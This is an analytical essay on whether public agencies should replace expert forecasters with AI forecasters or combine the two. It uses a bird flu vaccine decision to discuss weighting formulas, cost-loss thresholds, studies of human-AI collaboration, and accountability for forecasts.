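A forecast can't influence an event if nobody who could act on it sees it. Oesterheld and colleagues mention earlier proposals to have AI systems predict situations that their answers can't affect. An agency could show officials most of an AI forecaster's predictions, seal a random tenth until the outcomes are known, and score the forecaster only on the sealed ones.

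Sealing a forecast gives a clean measure of its accuracy, but it withholds warnings from people who need them. In the poultry example, sealing the forecast would mean no cull, and the chance of spread would be 20% instead of 2%. At $10 billion of harm per outbreak, sealing the forecast adds $1.8 billion in expected harm. Sealing is much easier to justify for frequent, minor events, such as small software failures, than for disasters.

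Hospitals can run a more useful version of the same experiment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend trials that randomly give some groups of doctors access to a model and then compare how patients fare, which measures the benefit of the forecasts as well as their accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials are expensive and sometimes unethical, and can take so long that the model is out of date by the end. Public health agencies could still randomize outbreak warnings across districts if outbreaks were common and local, but not if the threat were to the whole country.

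Shortening a forecast's time horizon is a relatively easy way to limit its effect on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues note that some COVID-19 forecasters predicted only a few weeks ahead, when new policies would have little time to change the numbers. The CDC's four-week forecasts of hospital admissions have the same advantage. But a few weeks' notice is only enough for responses such as moving staff between hospitals, not for producing a vaccine.

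*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that a model learning from past cases should give less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions may have influenced. This would slow the cycle in which a 9% chance of survival becomes 0%. But it would also leave the model with less data, and the discounted cases would often be those in which someone acted on the forecast.

### The experts' forecasts have effects too

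An agency would face the same problems if it relied on its virologists instead. If newspapers report the virologists' 20% forecast, farmers and ministers will react to it just as they would to an AI's. Experts may also have more at stake, since a virologist's funding can depend on how seriously the government takes flu.

*Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021) discusses comatose patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients die, and the predictions appear correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that this obstructs learning even when the patients would have died anyway, because the doctors never find out whether they were right.

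AI could spread such errors further, since many hospitals may share one model. But an AI forecaster is easier to question. The agency can ask it about twenty possible policies in an afternoon and seal the answers before anyone reads them. Virologists who seal a forecast still know what they predicted, and that could influence their advice to a minister.

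## Replacing experts or combining them with AI: theory and experiments

Before it lets an AI forecast replace the virologists' estimate, the health agency needs to know more than which of the two is usually closer. Philosophers of probability have a strict norm for such cases. A source counts as an expert for you on a class of questions if, on learning that it gives an event probability p, you should believe p too, whatever else you know:

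your probability of the event, given the source's p and everything else you know = p

The words "everything else you know" make this condition much harder to satisfy than calibration, which only requires that about 2% of the events given a 2% chance happen. Suppose the virologists' estimates were well above the AI's for a fifth of the events it gave a 2% chance, and 6% of that fifth happened, compared with 1% of the rest. The AI is perfectly calibrated on these forecasts, because 2% of the events happened overall, but the virologists still shouldn't adopt its estimate.

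### Private information

When the norm fails, it is usually because experts have private information. Suppose the virologists have unpublished laboratory results showing a mutation ten times as common in strains that go on to spread between people as in strains that don't. The AI's 2% means odds of 2 to 98. The mutation multiplies those odds by ten, to 20 to 98, or a probability of 17%. A virologist who adopted the 2% would be ignoring the results, but a minister who doesn't know about them and has no other estimate might be right to adopt it.

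The agency can often fix this by giving the AI forecaster the results and asking for a new forecast. If the new forecast is 17%, the virologists may have nothing left to add. An AI can be better than experts at weighing evidence but have less of it, and in that case deferring to it is justified only once it has the experts' evidence. But experts can't always share what they know. The results may be confidential, or a virologist may distrust one country's case reports after years of dealing with its laboratories and find that hard to explain in a prompt.

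### How much weight each forecast should get

If neither forecast makes the other redundant, the agency should combine them. Suppose that neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low. The AI typically misses the true chance by a, the experts typically miss it by e, and their errors have a correlation of r. If the AI's forecast gets weight w and the experts' gets 1 − w, the average squared error of the combination is

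w²a² + (1 − w)²e² + 2w(1 − w)rae

The third term is the error the two share. The total is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which gives the AI's best weight:

w = (e² − rae) / (a² + e² − 2rae)

Economists have studied such combinations since Bates and Granger's work in 1969. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) cites that work in its study of when a model improves on an existing forecast. The weights below are best when the AI typically misses by 10 percentage points (a = 0.10) and the experts by 12 (e = 0.12).

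| Correlation of errors | AI's best weight | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | 0.077 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.096 |
| 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

The experts' weight falls to zero only when r reaches a/e, which is 0.83 here, and it is negative above that. If the AI's typical error were only 4 points, the threshold would fall to 0.33. Replacement is therefore right when the AI is far more accurate, or when it is somewhat more accurate and the experts make nearly all the same mistakes as the AI.

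When the experts' and the AI's errors have a correlation of 0.3, a plain average achieves almost nine tenths of the gain that the best weights would give over the AI alone. But once the experts' typical error is about 1.5 times the AI's, the plain average is less accurate than the AI alone, although giving the experts a little weight would still improve accuracy until their error was 3.3 times the AI's.

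These errors are the differences between the forecasts and the true chance, which nobody can observe. Errors measured against actual outcomes also include shared luck, which inflates their correlation, so the agency shouldn't compare that raw correlation with the 0.83 limit. But the luck cancels out in the formula for w, so the agency can calculate the weight from actual outcomes if it uses them for all three quantities.

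Noise in the estimate of the best weight is a harder problem. With 100 shared questions, the 95% interval around an estimate of 0.63 would run from about 0.13 to 1.13, a range that includes both nearly ignoring the AI and nearly ignoring the experts. Reducing the margin to 0.2 either way would take about 600 questions.

The vaccine decision depends on these weights. Giving the AI's 2% a weight of 0.63 and the panel's 20% a weight of 0.37 produces a forecast of 8.7%, and the agency doesn't buy the vaccine, but equal weights produce 11%, which leads it to buy. The decision changes when the AI's weight is 0.56, and no track record of realistic length could show whether the AI should get more or less than that. If the agency averages log-odds instead, which suits small probabilities better, an AI weight of only 0.32 is enough to stop the purchase.

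### Which disagreements matter

An agency doesn't have to settle every disagreement between its forecasters. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L, then doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the chance of the event. The agency should act when

p > C / L

Suppose that for a different strain the AI forecasts a 1% chance of an outbreak and the virologists forecast 3%, and that an outbreak would again do $10 billion of harm. A measure that costs $200 million has a threshold of 2%, so the agency should act if it believes the virologists but not if it believes the AI. Believing the wrong forecast costs $100 million on average in either case. For a $1 billion vaccine, the threshold is 10%. Both forecasts are well below that, so the agency can decline the vaccine without deciding whom to believe.

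The agency could therefore have an AI forecaster check hundreds of threats and save its virologists' time for those it rates near a threshold. But the AI could wrongly rate a threat's probability as nearly zero, so the virologists should also check a random sample of the threats it rated that low.

The threshold is also uncertain. If the $200 million measure prevents only half the harm, the threshold doubles to 4%, and both forecasts are too low to justify it. An agency might learn more from studying how well the measure works than from arguing over whether the probability is 1% or 3%.

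### When nobody knows how good the AI is

The best weight assumes that the agency knows a, e and r. With a new model or an unfamiliar risk, it doesn't. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask what a decision-maker can still be sure of. If she knows exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the truth, any new information in them will help her. If she knows only that they have at least some minimum relation to it, she can be sure of a gain when her errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. When the errors are positively correlated, she can be sure of a gain only if

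shared error < AI's minimum signal × share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise

Shared error is the covariance of the expert's and the AI's errors, and the signal is the covariance of the AI's forecasts with the truth. If half the variation in an expert's estimates is noise, the expert can be sure of gaining from an AI of unknown quality only if the shared error is less than half the AI's minimum signal. If only a tenth is noise, the shared error must be less than a tenth of that signal. The condition is therefore stricter for better experts, whose estimates contain less noise.

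Byun and Wilder also derive a rule for yes-or-no decisions. Simplified, the agency gives the AI only the smallest weight it surely deserves, and the AI overrules the experts only if that weight moves the combined estimate across the threshold. Suppose the smallest weight is 0.3. Combining the panel's 20% with the AI's 2% then gives 14.6%, which is still above 10%, so the agency buys the vaccine. If the panel had estimated 12%, the combined estimate would be 9%, and the AI would overrule the panel. The rule favours the experts because it starts from their estimate. An agency that started from the AI's estimate would instead give the panel only the smallest weight it surely deserves.

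Byun and Wilder's forecasting evidence is weaker than their theory. They compared GPT-5 models with 7,383 human forecasts from ForecastBench and found an error correlation of 0.96. Combining the two was no better than recalibrating the human forecasts. But they report an average squared error (Brier score) of 0.514 for the human forecasts, about twice the error from always answering 50%. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Harford (2026) reports an index score for ordinary people on the same benchmark that converts to a Brier score of about 0.14. The gap suggests a different scale or a fault in the data, and chance outcomes that affect both sets of errors would inflate the correlation in any case. On predictions of social science experiments, the correlation was only 0.22, and combining reduced the error by about 3%.

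### Formulas against clinicians

Researchers were studying whether people should overrule a more accurate method long before language models existed. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed studies that compared clinicians' predictions about patients and prisoners with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas did as well or better in nearly all the studies. Meehl thought some exceptions were justified. For example, if a formula gives a man a high chance of going to the cinema on Friday, someone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Later work in this tradition found that clinicians who could override a formula usually did worse than the formula alone, because they made too many exceptions.

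Mellers, McCoy and Tetlock describe geopolitics as "algorithm-unfriendly" because its evidence is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. People therefore made the forecasts, and algorithms combined them. Language models partly remove this obstacle because they can process a diplomatic statement without anyone first turning it into numbers, but they have no obvious advantage in choosing comparable past events.

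### Giving forecasters an assistant

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with language models as advisers. In November 2023, 991 people forecast six quantities for the end of December, such as the dollar's value in roubles and the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean. Some could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like a superforecaster. Others could consult the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts.

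The good assistant reduced people's errors by 24% compared with the control group, and the deliberately bad one reduced them by 28%. Without one question about Bitcoin's computing power, which distorted the comparison, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the bad one. People evidently didn't just copy the bad assistant's answers, because its own estimate of the number of migrants was 471% too high, yet the people who used it did about as well on that question as the control group.

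The experiment didn't score the AI assistants' own forecasts alongside the participants', so it can't show whether the participants improved on them. A health agency that already has an AI forecast needs to know whether virologists who have seen it will improve on it.

### People and AI against the better of the two

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have reviewed the relevant experiments twice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024) covered 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI. The results are in standard deviations of performance, and a negative number means the combination did worse.

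| Human-AI combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People usually do better with AI than without it, but on average the combination does worse than the better of the two alone. The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers identify the better of the two from the same results, and its score is often partly luck. An agency also doesn't always know in advance which one is better. In the 2026 review, only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects came from experiments that tested the AI alone, and the tasks extend far beyond forecasting. AI agents did most of that review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

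In the 2024 review, combinations beat both people and AI by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One of the reviewed studies shows this difference in two of its three tasks, all of which used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. A person made the final decision in nearly all the reviewed experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

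If that is right, experts can safely make the final forecast on subjects where they are more accurate than the AI, but need to be more cautious about overruling it where they are less accurate. Good generalists and AI systems are now about equally accurate on ordinary questions, which fall between these two cases. Nobody has measured whether virologists or AI systems forecast bird flu more accurately.

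Dividing the work between experts and AI may be better than letting either make the final judgment. In the 2026 review, combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because those experiments may have differed in other ways. The health agency could have its virologists estimate the chance that the strain adapts to people, where laboratory work matters most. The AI could estimate the chance that an outbreak then escapes containment, since there are many past outbreaks to compare. The agency would multiply the two probabilities to get its forecast.

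### A trial on live markets

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot that did score the AI on its own. Students and other adults in Berkeley, California, worked in teams of three on live Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had no AI, and others could use one of four language models. Each member submitted a separate forecast, and Ming sorted those who used AI by how they had worked with it.

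| Forecasters | Number | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| Adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 0.317 |
| Questioned the model and revised their view repeatedly | 9 | 0.038 |
| Models alone, average of four | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 AI users averaged about 0.136, barely better than people without AI and much worse than the models alone, although Ming emphasizes the nine who did better than the models. A manager who gave all staff a chatbot and averaged the results would see almost no benefit.

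People who had already made a guess and asked the model about it did worst. Their score of 0.317 was worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. Ming thinks they used the model to harden their views instead of testing them. This result isn't a good reason for an agency to avoid asking experts for an estimate before they see the AI's, because nobody assigned these participants to a way of working, and they may have been overconfident from the start. The agency can also combine the two estimates by formula, without asking the expert to revise.

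The pilot's evidence is too weak to support much more. Nine people in a group is very few, especially when teammates worked together on the same questions. The interval around the score for people without AI, 0.144 to 0.150, is surprisingly narrow given that each person answered only about ten questions. Ming also excluded one participant with a negative Brier score, which suggests an error in the data because Brier scores can't be negative. A larger replication is in preparation.

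In a side experiment, 30 people worked with a small model that responded with questions instead of answers. Among them, 30% worked in the most successful way, compared with 21% in the main group. Those who would have copied the model did about as well as people without AI. Nearly everyone rated their satisfaction with it at 1 or 2 out of 10, so an agency might struggle to get its experts to use such a tool.

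### Combining forecasts by formula

Many of the failures in these experiments come from what people do after they see the AI's answer. An agency can avoid these failures by collecting the human and AI forecasts separately and averaging them. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Abels and Lenaerts found in 2025 that mixed groups of people and language models beat groups of either kind alone. The people were individually less accurate than the models, but they differed more from one another.

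*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no such gain in a tournament on the success of new ventures. No pairing of a person with a model beat the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on its own, even when the person was the best human expert. Adding weak judges to strong ones generally made the predictions worse. Both results fit how a plain average behaves. It improves on the more accurate side when the two are similarly accurate and make different mistakes, but does worse than that side alone when the other is much less accurate.

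Showing people the AI's forecast first can also make their combined forecast less accurate. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites research in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but their combined judgment worse. Schoenegger and colleagues looked for this effect in their experiment and found no consistent sign of it. The effect would be more likely where everyone consults the same model and gets the same number.

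*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) tests a cheaper procedure, partly on geopolitical forecasts. A person and an AI judge a question separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The test converted every probability to a yes or a no. With a dividing line of 50%, the flu forecasts of 2% and 20% would both count as no, and nobody would consult a second virologist. An agency that used the procedure for risks should set the line at its own threshold of cost divided by loss. If that were 10%, the two forecasts would disagree and a second virologist would decide.

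### Judging an explanation

An official deciding whether to override a forecast will usually read the reasons for it. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied how well such reasons indicate a forecast's accuracy. A language model scored the written explanations for about 55,000 forecasts from the IARPA tournament that the Good Judgment Project won, rating each explanation on sixty patterns, such as using base rates or oversimplifying.

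The combined scores had a correlation of 0.23 with the accuracy of individual forecasts in the subset that people had also rated, compared with only 0.07 for people's own ratings of the explanations. Readers gave too much weight to length, which had a correlation of 0.62 with their average ratings but almost none with accuracy. In a second, more recent dataset, people's ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts about as well as the model's ratings did.

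People wrote all these explanations, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with AI forecasters. The danger is probably greater with AI, because AI can easily produce long explanations. The system that Astral Codex Ten tried attached 212 sources to its forecast about colds. A virologist's two-line note that a laboratory has found a new mutation could be more informative than all those sources, but it would look less thorough.

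Karvetski and colleagues found that their scores were better at identifying poor forecasters than at picking out the best. An official could likewise use explanations to catch forecasts based on a misreading of the question or an outdated report. But a long, sensible explanation isn't enough reason to drop a well-founded override.

### Superforecasters plus AI

Good Judgment favors "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". The company uses AI to write questions and reports but always keeps people involved in its work for clients. Its head, Warren Hatch, argues that when data is sparse and conditions are changing, "machines are backward looking by definition". This does not clearly distinguish machines from human superforecasters, who also start from past events.

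The company's examples are better. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. The superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, and they were right. Before the Fed's September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's probability was in the low 90s and an AI system's had dipped below 90%. But a company can choose which successes to describe. Giving 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.006, and a forecaster who often gives 100% will eventually be badly wrong.

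FutureEval comes closest to testing the company's position, because Metaculus's Pros may use language models and the bots work alone. The Pros and the bots scored almost the same in both 2026 seasons, so on ordinary questions, giving skilled people AI tools has not produced a clear advantage over AI alone. Averaging their forecasts would probably still help. If the two are equally accurate and typically differ by 10 percentage points, the average improves the Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025. An agency that already pays for both forecasts would get this small gain at no extra cost.

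In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch repeats the company's call for a proper competition between people and AI. The competition would be much more useful to agencies if it included the average of the human and AI forecasts as a third entry.

### The case for wide use

Scott Alexander's argument for AI forecasts in Astral Codex Ten depends less on accuracy than on cost, speed and public acceptance. Hiring superforecasters takes weeks and can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so institutions do it only for a few very important questions. He adds that people may accept an estimate of 11% from an AI but dismiss it as false precision from a person, because science fiction has taught them to expect machines to calculate odds. A well-known AI forecaster would also need less explaining than a panel of strangers with good forecasting records.

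The low cost of AI forecasts is a strong argument for using them, but their credibility can do harm as well as good. People who trust a number because a machine produced it will trust bad numbers too, and an official will find it harder to defend a justified override. Alexander also doubts that the public will listen, since people already ignore chatbots when it suits them.

Alexander has since said that AI systems remain unproven at conditional forecasts, such as the number of deaths if the government makes vaccination compulsory. Agencies often need these forecasts. He reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found the systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions. The experts he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a new test, and is also using a strategy game, Freeciv, to study causal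 forecasts. Unlike with an epidemic, researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

### Whether accuracy is what decision-makers lack

Some practitioners think both sides are wrong to focus on who should produce the probabilities. Forecasters have known for decades how to produce well-calibrated ones, but few governments or companies use them. A minister wants to know what to do, not just how likely an event is. In an outbreak, an explanation of how the virus spreads and what would slow it may be more useful than any percentage, because it also suggests options nobody had thought to ask about.

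Harford compares forecasting to writing an essay, where someone who has a chatbot do the writing misses the thinking that goes into it. A good scenario exercise brings experts and decision-makers together to work through what might happen, and they learn from that even if they never use the scenarios. He mentions research by Tetlock, Mellers and Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarization.

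These are good reasons not to treat a probability as the whole of an expert's advice, but weaker reasons to prefer the expert's probability. The agency can hold a workshop on how an outbreak would unfold and still take its probability, whether 2% or 20%, from whichever source deserves more weight. Once it has framed the decision as a $1 billion purchase with a 10% threshold, the accuracy of that probability matters a great deal.

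### Who answers for a forecast

Harvard Kennedy School reported on a panel where one speaker wanted prediction to lead up to a decision, but with "meaningful human judgment and human responsibility" before anyone acts. This is compatible with deferring to an AI forecast, because the forecast supplies only the probability in the cost-loss rule. People still have to decide how bad an outbreak would be, how much they are willing to spend and who should pay.

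Responsibility is difficult to assign because a single outcome can't show that a probability forecast was wrong. If the agency follows the 2% forecast and an outbreak occurs, the vendor can say that a 2% risk happens one time in fifty. The virologists could defend their 20% in a similar way if nothing happens. An inquiry can more fairly examine the officials' procedure, including why they chose this forecaster, whether the forecaster had the laboratory results, how they set the threshold, and who had the authority to override the forecast. An official who routinely signs off on whatever number the AI produces isn't adding any judgment to the decision.

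Fear of blame can also distort the choice between forecasts. The public will remember an agency that had no vaccine during a pandemic much longer than one that bought doses it never needed. Officials may therefore prefer the higher forecast, whether it comes from the experts or the AI. Or they may follow the AI because "the system gave 2%" is easier to defend than "I disagreed with the system". An agency can reduce both biases by fixing the threshold and the weights before the forecasts arrive.

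### If experts stop forecasting

Replacing experts could also be hard to reverse, because virologists who no longer estimate risks may get worse at it and new ones may never learn. The experiments provide little evidence of how likely this is. Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their results don't establish how working with AI affects learning or retaining skills, and most of the experiments measure performance on a task rather than over a career.

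Even if the virologists kept their skills, without their forecasts the agency would have nothing to compare the AI's with, and might not notice when a new version of the model got worse. It would also be less likely to discover private information. A virologist who has to make a forecast may phone a colleague about an odd laboratory result, but may not bother if the minister already has the AI's forecast.

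To prevent this, the agency could have its virologists answer a random share of questions before they see the AI's forecast. This would keep them in practice and show where they know more than the AI. The agency could also use both sets of forecasts on these questions to estimate the best weight, but at sixty questions a year, it would take ten years to estimate it to within 0.2.
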